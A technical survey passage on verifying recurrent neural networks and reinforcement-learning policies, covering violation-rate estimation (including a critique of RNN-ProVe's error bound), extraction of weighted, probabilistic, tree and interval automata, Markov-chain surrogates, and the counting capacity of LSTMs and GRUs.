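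Later work in reinforcement learning resembles the comparison of two networks. Muškardin learned automata that model an agent's environment and used them for differential testing, which compares how different agents behave in the same situations.

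## Estimating how often a recurrent policy misbehaves

An automaton of violations shows which sequences break a rule, but not how often a network breaks it in practice. This frequency matters particularly for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent's policy chooses each action from what the agent has observed, and is often a recurrent network if the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

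Two recurrent policies may both collide with obstacles after some histories, the first in one case in a thousand and the second in one in three. A yes/no verifier returns the same result for both, so comparing them requires measuring how often each one misbehaves.

### Replacing the policy with a finite controller

If an exact model of the environment is available, one can estimate the probability that a recurrent policy misbehaves by extracting a finite-state surrogate from the policy and running it in that model. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) does this for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which each action leads to a random next state and the agent receives an observation that several states may share.

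Their surrogate is a finite-state controller, an automaton that reads observations and chooses actions, possibly at random. To build it, they insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. The controller therefore has at most 3^B memory states, or 27 for B = 3. They run the modified policy in the POMDP and record how its memory changes after each action and observation.

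The controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between finitely many states with known probabilities, so a model checker can compute the exact probability that the agent meets its specification. In one small example, the agent must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 but cannot tell three states apart. A controller with one memory state that always moves up succeeds with probability ⅓, while one with two memory states can meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

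If a controller fails, Carr and colleagues examine its choices in the states that matter most for the specification. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training in those states. Otherwise, the researchers give the controller more memory. In the largest test, an environment with 160,000 states, a controller with nine memory states avoided the obstacles and reached its target with probability 0.98. The procedure took a little over two hours. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum, but in two of the six problems that a conventional solver could handle, the controller's cost was 9 to 10% above the solver's.

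The probability is exact for the controller but does not carry over to the network. Unlike the surrogates in the previous sections, the controller can replace the network in use, and the guarantee then covers the agent that acts. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to larger problems, using extraction methods that need only the policy's outputs. They also extend it to sets of possible environments, searching for the one in which the controller performs worst. They note that the recurrent policy's exact performance is generally intractable to compute, so researchers usually estimate it by simulation.

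### Why exact counting is hard

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define the violation rate of a feedforward network as the fraction of allowed inputs that cause a violation. Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any violations and whether it contains any non-violations. If the box contains only one kind, its rate is 0 or 1. If it contains both, the algorithm halves the box and repeats the checks on each half. For a tiny network with 10,201 possible inputs, it found 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7%.

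The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems that ask for the number of solutions, such as how many true/false assignments satisfy a 3SAT formula. Their proof builds a network in which each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the solutions.

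Marzari and Marchesini extend the result to recurrent networks by fixing the observation, considering a single step and treating the hidden state as the input, which leaves a feedforward problem. The recurrent problem includes this case, so it is also #P-hard. However, they measure a volume of hidden states, and a single point has volume 0, so each solution needs its own region. A ReLU network can provide these regions by treating hidden-state entries below ¼ as false and entries above ¾ as true. It outputs a violation only if no entry lies between these limits and the assignment satisfies the formula. Each solution then occupies a box with sides of ¼, so a three-variable formula with five solutions gives a total violation volume of 5/64.

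Sampling avoids this hardness by estimating the share instead of computing it exactly. For a recurrent policy, the harder problem is sampling only hidden states that some history can produce.

### A classifier for feasible hidden states

RNN-ProVe, which Marzari and Marchesini published in May 2026, learns to recognise the hidden states that a policy can have in a given situation. It works in four steps.

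1. During reinforcement learning, it records pairs (s, h), where s is the state of the environment and h is the policy's hidden state at that moment. Exploration methods that favour varied behaviour widen the range of histories in the record.
2. It trains a classifier, a small feedforward network, to predict whether a hidden state h is feasible in state s.
3. For a state of interest, such as a position in front of an obstacle, it draws random hidden states from a box and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
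4. It runs the policy on each accepted hidden state together with the observation in s. The number of undesired actions divided by the number of accepted hidden states is the estimated violation share.

The classifier is a surrogate for the set of feasible hidden states, not for the network's answers. Its errors are harder to detect than those of a learned automaton, where one run of the network is enough to check a word. Running the policy on a hidden state shows whether the action is bad, but not whether any history leads to that state. An individual violation from RNN-ProVe is therefore inconclusive unless someone finds a history that produces it.

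The recorded hidden states also have to match the policy under test. Training changes the weights, so a history that produced one hidden state early in training may produce a different one in the finished network. Running the recorded histories through the finished network would remove this mismatch.

### The error budget

Marzari and Marchesini divide the tolerated error ε into three parts and the tolerated failure probability δ into two:

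ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver

δ = δ_clf + δ_ver

Here ê is the classifier's error rate on a held-out validation set of M examples. The term ε_clf allows for the difference between the measured and true error rates, and ε_ver allows for the random choice of the N accepted hidden states. Hoeffding's inequality gives the minimum M from ε_clf and δ_clf, and the minimum N from ε_ver and δ_ver.

Their theorem states that the estimated share is then within ε of the true share with confidence at least 1 − δ.

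Their worked example asks for an error of at most 0.05 with 99.9% confidence. The classifier has a measured error of 0.01, which leaves 0.02 for each of the other two terms. Each part of δ is 0.0005, so both sample sizes are

ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 0.02²) = ln(4,000) / 0.0008 ≈ 10,368

The paper uses ln(2000) here and gives a result of 10,362. The logarithm should be ln(4000), which gives that result apart from a small rounding difference. The formula counts only accepted hidden states, so if the classifier accepts 13% of candidates, the method has to draw about 80,000.

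### Results on navigation and box pushing

The navigation tasks take place on grids where obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells. The agent sees only the neighbouring cells and must cross from one corner to the opposite one. A violation is an action that leads to a collision. In the box-pushing tasks, two agents must push a large box together, and a violation occurs when both stand in front of it but do not both push. The researchers trained ten policies for each task, all with GRU layers. The table gives the results for a million candidate hidden states at 99% confidence.

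| Task | GRU units | Hidden states accepted | Violation share | Published margin ε | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 4×4 | 4 | 127,359 | 1.42% | 1.0% | 0.027 |
| Navigation 8×8 | 8 | 110,293 | 13.37% | 1.05% | 0.021 |
| Navigation 16×16 | 12 | 127,015 | 0.79% | 2.61% | 0.022 |
| Box pushing 10×10 | 16 | 41,061 | 1.18% | 1.76% | 0.018 |
| Box pushing 20×20 | 32 | 65,027 | 1.73% | 2.12% | 0.048 |

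The margins are in percentage points, so the result for the 16×16 grid is consistent with any share from 0 to 3.4%. The times are too short to include training the classifier.

For comparison, Marzari and Marchesini adapted POPQORN, the linear bound method of Ko and colleagues, to compute the share without sampling. On the 4×4 grid it took 223 seconds and gave 1.44%. On the 8×8 grid it took 1,051 seconds and gave 13.01%, and on the 16×16 grid it had not finished after 45 minutes.

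Only the 4×4 comparison tests the classifier, because there the researchers could determine exactly which hidden states were feasible. Using the learned classifier instead of the exact check changed the baseline's result from 1.44% to 1.43%. On the 8×8 grid, the baseline and RNN-ProVe both relied on the classifier, so an error in it would have affected both. Three classifiers trained from different random starting points gave almost identical results, but if all three learned from the same data, their agreement would not reveal gaps in that data.

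Without the classifier to filter them, a million random hidden states gave a violation share of 23.87% on the 4×4 grid, almost 17 times the exact figure. The unfiltered shares on the 8×8 and 16×16 grids were 21.24% and 4.94%. Most of the apparent violations came from hidden states that the classifier labeled infeasible.

The 8×8 result also shows that average reward is an incomplete measure of safety. The policies performed well in training, yet about 13% of the accepted hidden states led to an action that ends in a collision. A map of the grid showed these failures clustered in certain cells near obstacles.

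### A gap in the proof

The proof bounds the total error by the sum of a sampling error and a classifier error. The bound on the sampling error is valid if the accepted hidden states are independent draws. For the classifier error, the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the validation set and uses the result, ê + ε_clf, as a bound on how much the classifier changes the violation share. But the inequality bounds only the classifier's true error rate, which is a different quantity.

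The classifier's error limits the error in the violating share if that share is measured over all hidden states in the box. If the classifier is wrong about 1% of the box, the part that is both accepted and violating can differ from the part that is both feasible and violating by at most 1% of the box. The theorem uses this kind of share, since it divides by the volume of the whole hidden-state space.

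The algorithm, however, divides by the number of accepted hidden states, and the tables report the resulting share. If 100 of 1,000 hidden states are feasible and ten of those 100 are violations, a classifier whose only errors are rejecting those ten has an error rate of 1%. It accepts only the other 90 feasible states, so the estimated share of violations is 0%, although the true share is 10%.

The choice of denominator greatly changes the estimated rate in the experiments. On the 4×4 grid, 1.42% of the 127,359 accepted hidden states is about 1,800 states, or only 0.18% of the million candidates. A margin of one percentage point around 0.18% would be of little use.

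The 16×16 grid shows how serious the gap can be. The classifier's measured accuracy was 98.36%. If the same accuracy held for the million candidates, it would have misjudged 16,400 of them. All of these could be infeasible hidden states that it wrongly accepted, which would make up 13% of the 127,015 it accepted. Alternatively, they could all be feasible hidden states that it wrongly rejected. If every one of those was a violation, the true share would be

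(1,003 + 16,400) / (127,015 + 16,400) ≈ 12.1%

where 1,003 is the number of violations among the accepted hidden states. The published estimate is 0.79%, and its margin allows at most 3.4%.

To repair the bound, we can divide the classifier's error by the share of candidates that it accepts, a:

ε = (ê + ε_clf) / a + ε_ver

This holds if the validation examples come from the same distribution as the candidates and have correct labels. The published margins match the original formula when ε_clf and ε_ver are equal. The same split gives the following corrected margins.

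| Navigation grid | Estimated share | Published margin | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1.42% | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 8×8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 5.3 |
| 16×16 | 0.79% | 2.61 | 17.2 |

These are worst cases, and the actual error can be much smaller, as the close match with the exact result on the 4×4 grid shows. No exact result is available to rule out the worst case on the 16×16 grid.

Correct labels are also hard to obtain. A recorded hidden state is feasible for the policy that produced it, but an unrecorded one may also be feasible and come from a rare history. If the training and validation data both label such states infeasible, the classifier can reject all of them and still have almost perfect measured accuracy. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well the record covers the feasible histories, but their formula has no term for histories missing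 from the record.

### Volume is not frequency

Measuring feasible hidden states by volume has a further difficulty in discrete environments. Each history is a finite sequence of observations, from which a policy with fixed weights computes one hidden state. The feasible hidden states are therefore separate points, whose total volume is 0 in exact arithmetic. With rounding, a GRU with four 32-bit units could have up to 2^128 hidden states, and even a billion feasible ones would be a fraction of only about 3 × 10^−30.

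A random draw from the box would thus almost never be exactly feasible, yet the classifier accepts around 13% of draws in the navigation tasks, presumably because it accepts hidden states close to recorded ones. This may be a reasonable surrogate if the policy chooses the same action throughout a small neighbourhood, but the result is then a share of these nearby states, not of the hidden states the policy can have.

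Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) met a similar problem in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their method uses the weights of a ReLU network to push polyhedra (shapes with flat sides) through it, then computes what share of the resulting output set satisfies a property. If the method enclosed a set in a shape of higher dimension, random samples from that shape would never hit the feasible part, leading to what they call a "0/0 dilemma". The method therefore uses enclosing shapes of the same dimension as the original set.

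In one test on a small network, 17.4% of the output set for steadily increasing inputs met the condition for a certain class. The share of those inputs that met it may be different, because a network can map half of its inputs into a tenth of its output range. If exactly that half violates a property, the violating share is 50% by input volume but 10% by output volume.

Even a correct volume would not show how often a policy fails in use. Suppose the feasible hidden states for a cell next to an obstacle form two regions. One takes up 99% of the volume and contains no violations, while every hidden state in the other is a violation. The violation share is then 1%, but the agent chooses the wrong action on 90% of its visits if its usual route to the cell puts its hidden state in the small region that often.

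One can estimate how often a policy misbehaves in use by running it in its environment and counting the visits on which it does so. This method needs no classifier, but it seldom reaches unusual histories. The binomial bounds from the section on sampling apply if one visit is chosen at random from each independent run. Marzari and Marchesini interpret their percentages as the likelihood of undesired behaviour after arbitrary feasible histories, which is meant to show how a policy copes with noise and unfamiliar routes. A low value of one measure does not imply a low value of the other.

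Neither figure is the probability that a whole run goes wrong. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of a bad action at each of 50 decisions, it would make at least one in 39% of its runs. In practice the decisions are not independent, because each action affects what the agent meets next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe over a long run as small errors accumulate. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) addresses whole runs with an algorithm that derives upper and lower bounds on the probability that a neural policy is unsafe.

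### Rare violations and continuous observations

Marzari and Marchesini state that RNN-ProVe is less suitable when violations are extremely rare, because the number of samples grows with 1/ε², where ε is the sampling margin. Estimating a violation rate of one in 10,000 with ε also set to one in 10,000 would take about 415 million accepted hidden states at the confidence used in their worked example. In very small environments, they recommend listing all feasible histories instead of sampling.

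However, more samples cannot reduce the contribution of the classifier's error. On the 16×16 grid, ê alone is 1.64%, twice the estimated violation share. Under the published formula, showing that the true share is below 1% would therefore require a better classifier.

The method also assumes discrete states, actions and observations. For continuous ones, such as readings from a distance sensor, Marzari and Marchesini suggest dividing the range into finitely many values or computing a set that encloses all reachable hidden states. They leave both extensions to future work.

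### Several agents with separate memories

In the box-pushing tasks, each agent has its own network and hidden state, and the rule concerns what the two agents do together. The published results list a separate classifier accuracy for each agent. If each classifier examines only its own agent's hidden state, both can accept a pair of hidden states that no shared history produces. For example, one agent's hidden state might reflect that the box has moved, and the other's that it has not. Each could occur on its own, but they could not occur at the same time. A reliable estimate would require testing the two hidden states together.

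The sample counts for these tasks are also puzzling. On the 10×10 grid, RNN-ProVe accepted 20,320 of 100,000 candidates but only 41,061 of a million, and on the 20×20 grid the number accepted also only doubled. If the draws were independent and had a fixed chance of acceptance, ten times as many candidates should give about ten times as many acceptances. The larger runs must therefore have differed somehow from the smaller ones, and the margin of error applies only if the accepted draws are independent.

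In 2025, *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* described a method for verifying systems of several recurrent agents. Marzari and Marchesini's later claim that existing methods for verifying RNNs are not designed for cooperative agents is therefore too broad. The 2025 paper's tests included groups of two and four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight units, that had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The verifier checked, for example, whether the first agent would reach a landmark and stay there, over periods of up to nine steps.

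This method starts from the permitted initial states and follows the environment and all the agents' memories forward together. Its exact version therefore considers only combinations of hidden states that can occur in the model, and it needs no classifier. However, its computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The method also gives a yes/no answer that covers every behaviour the environment model permits, whereas RNN-ProVe estimates a share. A group of agents that fails only after one extremely unlikely sequence of events would therefore get the same answer as a group that fails almost every time.

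## Surrogates for probabilities, nested structure and numerical inputs

A DFA only accepts or rejects its input, has no memory beyond its finitely many states, and reads symbols from a finite alphabet. It therefore cannot represent a network's output probabilities, nesting of unlimited depth, or real-valued inputs. Richer surrogates can represent these, but some are so expressive that no algorithm can check every property on them.

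### How a weighted automaton scores a word

A weighted automaton gives every word a numerical score. Each transition has a weight. The score is the sum, over all paths that read the word, of the product of the weights along the path. In matrix form, α is a row of starting weights, β is a column of final weights, and each letter x has a matrix M(x) of transition weights. The score of a word x₁x₂…x_m is

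α M(x₁) M(x₂) … M(x_m) β

In a probabilistic automaton, the weights are probabilities. Suppose a network generates sequences of the commands o and c, and a two-state automaton describes it exactly. The automaton is in *warned* if the last command was o and in *clear* otherwise.

| State | Probability of o | Probability of c | Probability of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *clear* | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
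| *warned* | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The row vector for "oo" starts at (1, 0) and becomes (0, 0.2) after the first o and (0, 0.02) after the second. Multiplying by the probability of ending gives a score of 0.004.

The automaton also shows how often the network breaks the rule "never two o in a row". Let p and q be the probabilities of a future violation from *clear* and *warned*:

p = 0.6p + 0.2q

q = 0.1 + 0.7p

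The solution is p = 1/13, so about 7.7% of the generated sequences break the rule.

This automaton is deterministic, so each word follows only one path. An algorithm can therefore also find the most probable forbidden word by searching for the path with the largest product. In a general weighted automaton, several paths can contribute to a word's score, and no algorithm can decide whether some word scores above a given threshold.

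### Learning scores from a table

The original L* algorithm cannot learn most weighted automata, because it needs a new state for every distinct row of its table. *Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) uses a small example in which a word of j a's has the score 2^j − 1.

| Beginning | Ending λ | Ending a |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 3 |
| aa | 3 | 7 |

Each additional a produces a new row, so L* would never finish. But the row for "aa" is three times the row for "a" minus twice the row for λ, and all later rows are also linear combinations of the rows for "a" and λ. A weighted automaton with two states is therefore enough. In general, the smallest possible number of states is the rank of the complete table, which is the smallest number of rows whose linear combinations give all the others.

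Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, filled such a table with a network's outputs. They then used singular value decomposition to approximate it by a table of lower rank and computed the automaton's weights from that. The method needs only queries to the network.

The tests used GRU networks trained on 48 synthetic problems and two real datasets. On all but two of the synthetic problems, the automaton predicted test sequences about as well as the network did, but individual predictions were sometimes much worse. On one problem where the overall fit was within 7% of the network's, the automaton scored at best 0.44 out of 1 for ranking the most likely next symbols.

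The scores can also be negative, unlike the network's probabilities. On fuel readings from trucks, the largest automata gave negative scores to more than 40% of test words. Ayache and colleagues treat negative scores as zero and argue that the network gives these words extremely low probabilities. Such words hardly affect the overall fit, but they may be the rare sequences a verifier needs to find. Negative scores can also cancel positive ones when a verifier adds up the scores of all forbidden words.

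### Probabilistic automata with a tolerance

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid negative scores by learning a deterministic probabilistic automaton. Their version of L* records the probability of each symbol given the symbols before it. Whole-word probabilities would work less well because they approach zero for long words, making those words look alike.

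A network may produce slightly different probabilities after every sequence, so the learner treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t. With t = 0.1, 0.50 matches 0.58 and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 does not match 0.66. The learner therefore forms clusters in which every pair of rows is within the tolerance, and splits a cluster if the same letter would lead from its rows to different clusters.

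The tolerance can hide differences that matter for a property. In the two-state example, the probabilities in *clear* and *warned* differ by at most 0.1, so the learner merges the states at t = 0.1. The one-state automaton always gives o a probability of 0.2 and c a probability of 0.6. It passes every equivalence test because each prediction is within the tolerance, but its estimate of the share of sequences that break the rule is 1/7, or 14.3%, almost twice the true share.

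Weiss and colleagues had a similar problem on a benchmark from SPiCe, a sequence prediction competition. At t = 0.1 the learner stopped with one state, and its most likely next symbol differed from the network's at 38% of positions. With t = 0.05 and no minimum probability for new rows, it built 152 states and the error fell to 9%.

The table compares their method with the spectral method of Ayache and colleagues and with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones. Each percentage is the share of positions where the surrogate and the network disagree about the most likely next symbol.

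| Task | Probabilistic automaton | Weighted automaton | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 1 | 9% | 32% | 34% |
| SPiCe 2 | 8% | 26% | 28% |
| SPiCe 4 (English verbs) | 30% | 45% | 10% |
| Parity of two symbols | 0% | 0% | 19% |

The parity task depends on the whole history, which an n-gram cannot store. The learner took 55 seconds to recover the task's four states exactly. On the English verbs, the learner reached its size limit of about 5,000 states without passing an equivalence test, and the n-gram did much better.

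The equivalence test used at most 500 samples, and the paper does not derive a numerical error bound from them. It does guarantee that the automaton stays within the tolerance on every sequence recorded in the table, even if the user stops the learner early.

### Using hidden states to find wrong scores

In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) use the network's hidden states to search for words that the surrogate scores wrongly. They fit a function that maps each hidden state to the corresponding row vector of the weighted automaton. The search then favours words that lead to unexplored parts of this vector space.

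For LSTMs trained on randomly generated weighted automata, the surrogate's typical error was about 0.02 on outputs scaled between 0 and 1. A plain search in order of word length did equally well when it had enough time and the training words were uniformly random. The hidden states helped more when the training data excluded certain patterns. The surrogates ran about 1,300 times as fast as the networks.

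Another network scored balanced brackets by nesting depth, with ½ for depth one and ¾ for depth two, and gave unbalanced words 0. The extracted automata handled only depth one or two, depending on how long the search continued in each region. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that the regression method has no theoretical guarantee.

A designer who has not yet trained the network can avoid extraction. *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) trains a network that updates its state with the same matrix calculation as a probabilistic automaton. During training, a temperature setting gradually pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 until the network behaves as a DFA. The method learned automata with up to 30 states and tolerated some wrong labels. Model checking the resulting DFA verifies the trained model itself, but the method cannot verify an existing LSTM or GRU.

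### Context-free grammars for nested structure

Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtain a context-free grammar from the sequence of DFAs that L* proposes for a network. They look for a pattern that repeats as the DFAs grow, express it as a set of rules and convert the rules into a grammar.

An algorithm can check any context-free surrogate against a property given as a DFA, but not in general against another context-free grammar. Visibly pushdown grammars avoid this problem by restricting how a machine uses its stack, a memory where it can add or remove items only at the top. Each letter has the same effect every time the machine reads it, which is to add an item, remove one or leave the stack unchanged. Opening and closing brackets fit this pattern, but palindromes do not, because the same letter would have to add an item in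 the first half of the word and remove one in the second.

With this restriction, checking inclusion between two languages is decidable even if both allow unlimited nesting. *Visibly Rational Expressions*, by Bozzelli and Sánchez, shows that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for a notation that covers all visibly pushdown languages, so the worst case takes exponential time.

Barbot, Bollig and colleagues learn these grammars from networks in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021). They turn each well-nested word into a tree. An opening bracket becomes a node with two branches, one for the text inside the brackets and one that starts with the matching closing bracket. A tree automaton then works from the leaves to the root and gives each node a state. Two states and three rules are enough for balanced brackets:

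- An empty leaf is *complete*.
- A closing bracket followed by a *complete* tree is *closing*.
- An opening bracket with a *complete* tree inside and a *closing* tree after it is *complete*.

The automaton accepts if the root is *complete*. The same rules work at any depth because the tree represents the nesting. A version of L* learns the tree automaton, using a table whose rows are trees and whose columns are trees with one gap. To test a hypothesis, Barbot and colleagues combine random sampling with a search guided by the network's hidden states. They describe their results on a set of RNNs as good but preliminary, and had not compared the method with algorithms that learn pushdown automata directly.

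da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, replace this test with random trees and Angluin's sample sizes, which adds a PAC guarantee and removes the need for hidden states. With ε and δ at 0.005, the learner produced grammars with one to seven rules for the 15 languages from the 2021 work. The targets in this test were known visibly pushdown languages, so it shows that the learner works but not how well it copes with a network's errors.

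The bound also applies to random trees, not random words. Many random trees do not represent a well-nested word, and the original method labels all of these "no" without running the network. Agreement on these trees is therefore automatic, so the error rate among well-nested words alone may be far above ε.

This shortcut also hides violations. Da Silva and Yovine tested a transformer trained on balanced brackets, and the original method returned exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. But when they ran the network on 78 of the trees that the method had rejected automatically, it accepted 33 unbalanced words. A modified learner that also queried the network on such words made 12,001 of these queries, and the network accepted 9,535. A verifier who checked only the extracted grammar would have wrongly concluded that the network accepts only balanced brackets.

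These methods require the user to state which letters open and close a nested part. The algorithm in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) needs the same information, although it learns from a fixed set of labelled words rather than queries. Another learner, V-Star, instead infers the nesting structure from inputs such as JSON and XML.

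### Intervals and registers for numerical inputs

A network that reads sensor values has no finite alphabet. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) learn automata whose transitions are labelled with sets of inputs instead of letters. In their experiments these sets are intervals, or boxes if each input has several numbers.

The user divides the possible inputs into a finite number of classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The algorithm records the network's inputs, hidden states and outputs on many sequences and combines them into a tree. For example, four sequences begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3. These numbers belong to the same class, so the tree has one transition for them, labelled with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. Each node also stores a box that contains the hidden states observed there.

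The algorithm then merges nodes if they agree on whether to accept and the centres of their boxes point in nearly the same direction. Since it compares only directions, it cannot distinguish hidden states such as (1, 1) and (3, 3). This could be a problem for a network that counts by increasing its hidden values.

The experiments used the seven Tomita grammars and a numerical version of each, in which numbers from −10 to 0 and from 0 to 10 replace the two letters. One of these languages forbids three negative numbers in a row. The automata had one to four states, took a few seconds to learn and agreed with the networks on all the test sequences. However, whether a sequence belongs to one of the numerical languages depends only on the signs of its numbers, and the user had already divided the inputs into classes by sign, so the results do not show how well the method works when the right division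 is unknown. The algorithm can detect that a division is too coarse if two recorded sequences pass through the same classes but have different outputs.

Slimi and colleagues guarantee that the automaton covers every recorded run, but not every run of the network. In the example above, an automaton built from only those four sequences would have no transition for a first input of 5, so it could satisfy a property that the network violates on that input. The paper measures agreement and gives no probability bound.

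Checking the automaton is decidable if the property also uses intervals. The endpoints of all the intervals divide the number line into finitely many pieces, and a model checker can treat each piece as a letter.

A register automaton stores earlier values in registers and compares them with new ones. It can therefore express comparisons between inputs, such as "every number is larger than the one before", which intervals cannot. Inclusion remains decidable for deterministic register automata that only test which values are equal or larger. It becomes undecidable if they can also do unrestricted arithmetic on their registers, because they can then simulate a general-purpose computer. The register automata of Hong and colleagues, described earlier, come with a statistical bound on disagreement.

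### Markov chains built from hidden states

A Markov chain can express how often a disturbance affects a network, which a yes/no robustness check cannot. To build one, a verifier runs the network on many sequences, divides the recorded hidden states into regions and counts how often the network moves from each region to another. If 10 of 200 visits to one region lead directly to another, the estimated probability of that transition is 5%.

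Okudono and colleagues describe DeepStellar, a 2019 tool that extracts Markov chains from a network's behaviour on its training data and uses them to guide testing and detect adversarial inputs. Marble, a 2020 tool, uses such models to measure how robust a network is.

A model checker can compute exact probabilities for the chain, such as the probability of reaching a region where the network gives the wrong answer, as it can for the finite controllers in the previous section. But here the transition probabilities are estimates, and the chain does not record where in a region the hidden state was.

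The toy parity network shows how much this can matter. Suppose one region contains its hidden states (0, 0) and (1, 0), and another contains (2, 1). If o and c are equally likely, one in three steps from the first region leads to (2, 1) in long runs. The chain therefore assigns probability ⅓ to reaching (2, 1) after one letter. The true probability is 0, because the network starts at (0, 0) and needs at least two letters to get there. Smaller regions would correct this error, but more data would not.

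### Which surrogates can carry a bound

| Surrogate | How the methods above learn it | Checking a property | Evidence of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton | low-rank table or weighted L* | undecidable whether any word exceeds a threshold | measured fit |
| Deterministic probabilistic automaton | L* with a tolerance | decidable | measured fit, plus the tolerance on recorded sequences |
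| Visibly pushdown grammar | L* for trees | decidable if the property is also visibly pushdown | PAC bound over random trees in the 2026 version |
| Interval automaton | merging recorded runs | decidable for interval properties | measured fit |
| Register automaton | randomised search | depends on the operations allowed | PAC bound on disagreement |
| Markov chain | counting moves between regions | decidable | estimated frequencies |

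Surrogates whose fit has only been measured could also have a probability bound. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) notes that random sampling can replace the search for counterexamples when learning weighted automata. A verifier must then decide what score difference counts as a disagreement. Suppose a random test shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that the network and the surrogate differ by more than 0.05 on at most a fraction ε of words. If the surrogate scores every forbidden word below 0.45, any forbidden word that the network scores at 0.5 or more is one of these disagreements. The total probability of such words is therefore at most ε, with the same confidence.

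## Which architectures the methods cover

A verification method can often run on a network without giving a useful answer. Black-box learning can run on almost any architecture because L* and its variants need only a finite alphabet and a yes/no answer that stays the same when the learner repeats a query. They can query a simple RNN, an LSTM, a GRU, a transformer or a state space model (a recurrent design with a linear update, such as Mamba). The PAC bound also applies to all of these architectures.

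White-box methods need new mathematics for each type of cell, as the separate bounds for ReLU, LSTM gates and Mamba illustrate.

Whether a black-box learner produces a usable surrogate depends mainly on the network's memory, because a small DFA can fit only if the network distinguishes few situations. Training determines which situations the network distinguishes, within the limits of its architecture.

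### Which networks can count

An LSTM updates each entry of its cell state by

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t

where f_t and i_t are gates between 0 and 1, and g_t is new content between −1 and 1. Suppose both gates stay at 1, and g_t is 1 for the letter a and −1 for the letter b. Then c_t is the number of a's minus the number of b's. A GRU's update is a weighted average instead:

h_t = z_t h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) g_t

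Each entry of a GRU's state is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range and cannot keep growing. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, conclude that LSTMs can count without limit at finite precision, while GRUs and simple RNNs with tanh cannot. A simple RNN with ReLU can count by adding up increments in one unit and decrements in another.

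Trained networks showed the same difference. The researchers trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, to accept words made of n a's followed by n b's, for n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256. The GRU wrongly accepted words with one extra b from n = 39 onward, well within its training range. On 1,000 test words the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%.

The LSTM failed on longer words because its counter was slightly inexact. If each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, for example, the counter ends at 1 after 100 of each, as if there were one extra a. After n = 256, the network accepted words with one b too many. Random testing would almost never find this error, because any particular word of more than 500 letters has a probability below 2^−500 if a and b are equally likely.

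"Finite precision" here limits the digits after the point but allows whole numbers of any size. A real LSTM with 32-bit numbers is a finite-state machine, because a counter that goes up by 1 stops at 2^24, or about 16.8 million, where adding 1 no longer changes the stored number. The surrogate can still be large, because a DFA that accepts n a's followed by n b's for every n up to N needs 2N + 2 states, which is 514 for N = 256 and over 33 million for N = 2^24.

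### A hierarchy of memory

In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020), Merrill, Weiss and colleagues measure a network's memory by the number of different configurations it can reach on words of up to n letters. If that number is 2^T, the network has T bits of memory. To make the count exact, they analyse "saturated" networks. They multiply all the weights by a factor that grows without limit, which pushes every sigmoid to 0 or 1 and every tanh to −1, 0 or 1.

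A saturated simple RNN with ten units has at most 3^10 (59,049) hidden states, regardless of input length. A saturated LSTM counter can take 201 values on inputs of up to 100 letters and 2,001 on inputs of up to 1,000.

They call an RNN rationally recurrent if weighted automata can compute its hidden state. LSTMs are not rationally recurrent, which they show with a counter that goes up for each a and down for each b but never below 0. The table below gives the counter's value for several prefixes and suffixes.

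| Beginning | Ending λ | Ending b | Ending bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each row after the first has a 1 in a column where all earlier rows have 0, so no row is a linear combination of the rows above it. The rank therefore grows without limit as the table gets larger. A weighted automaton needs at least as many states as the rank, so no finite one can compute this counter.

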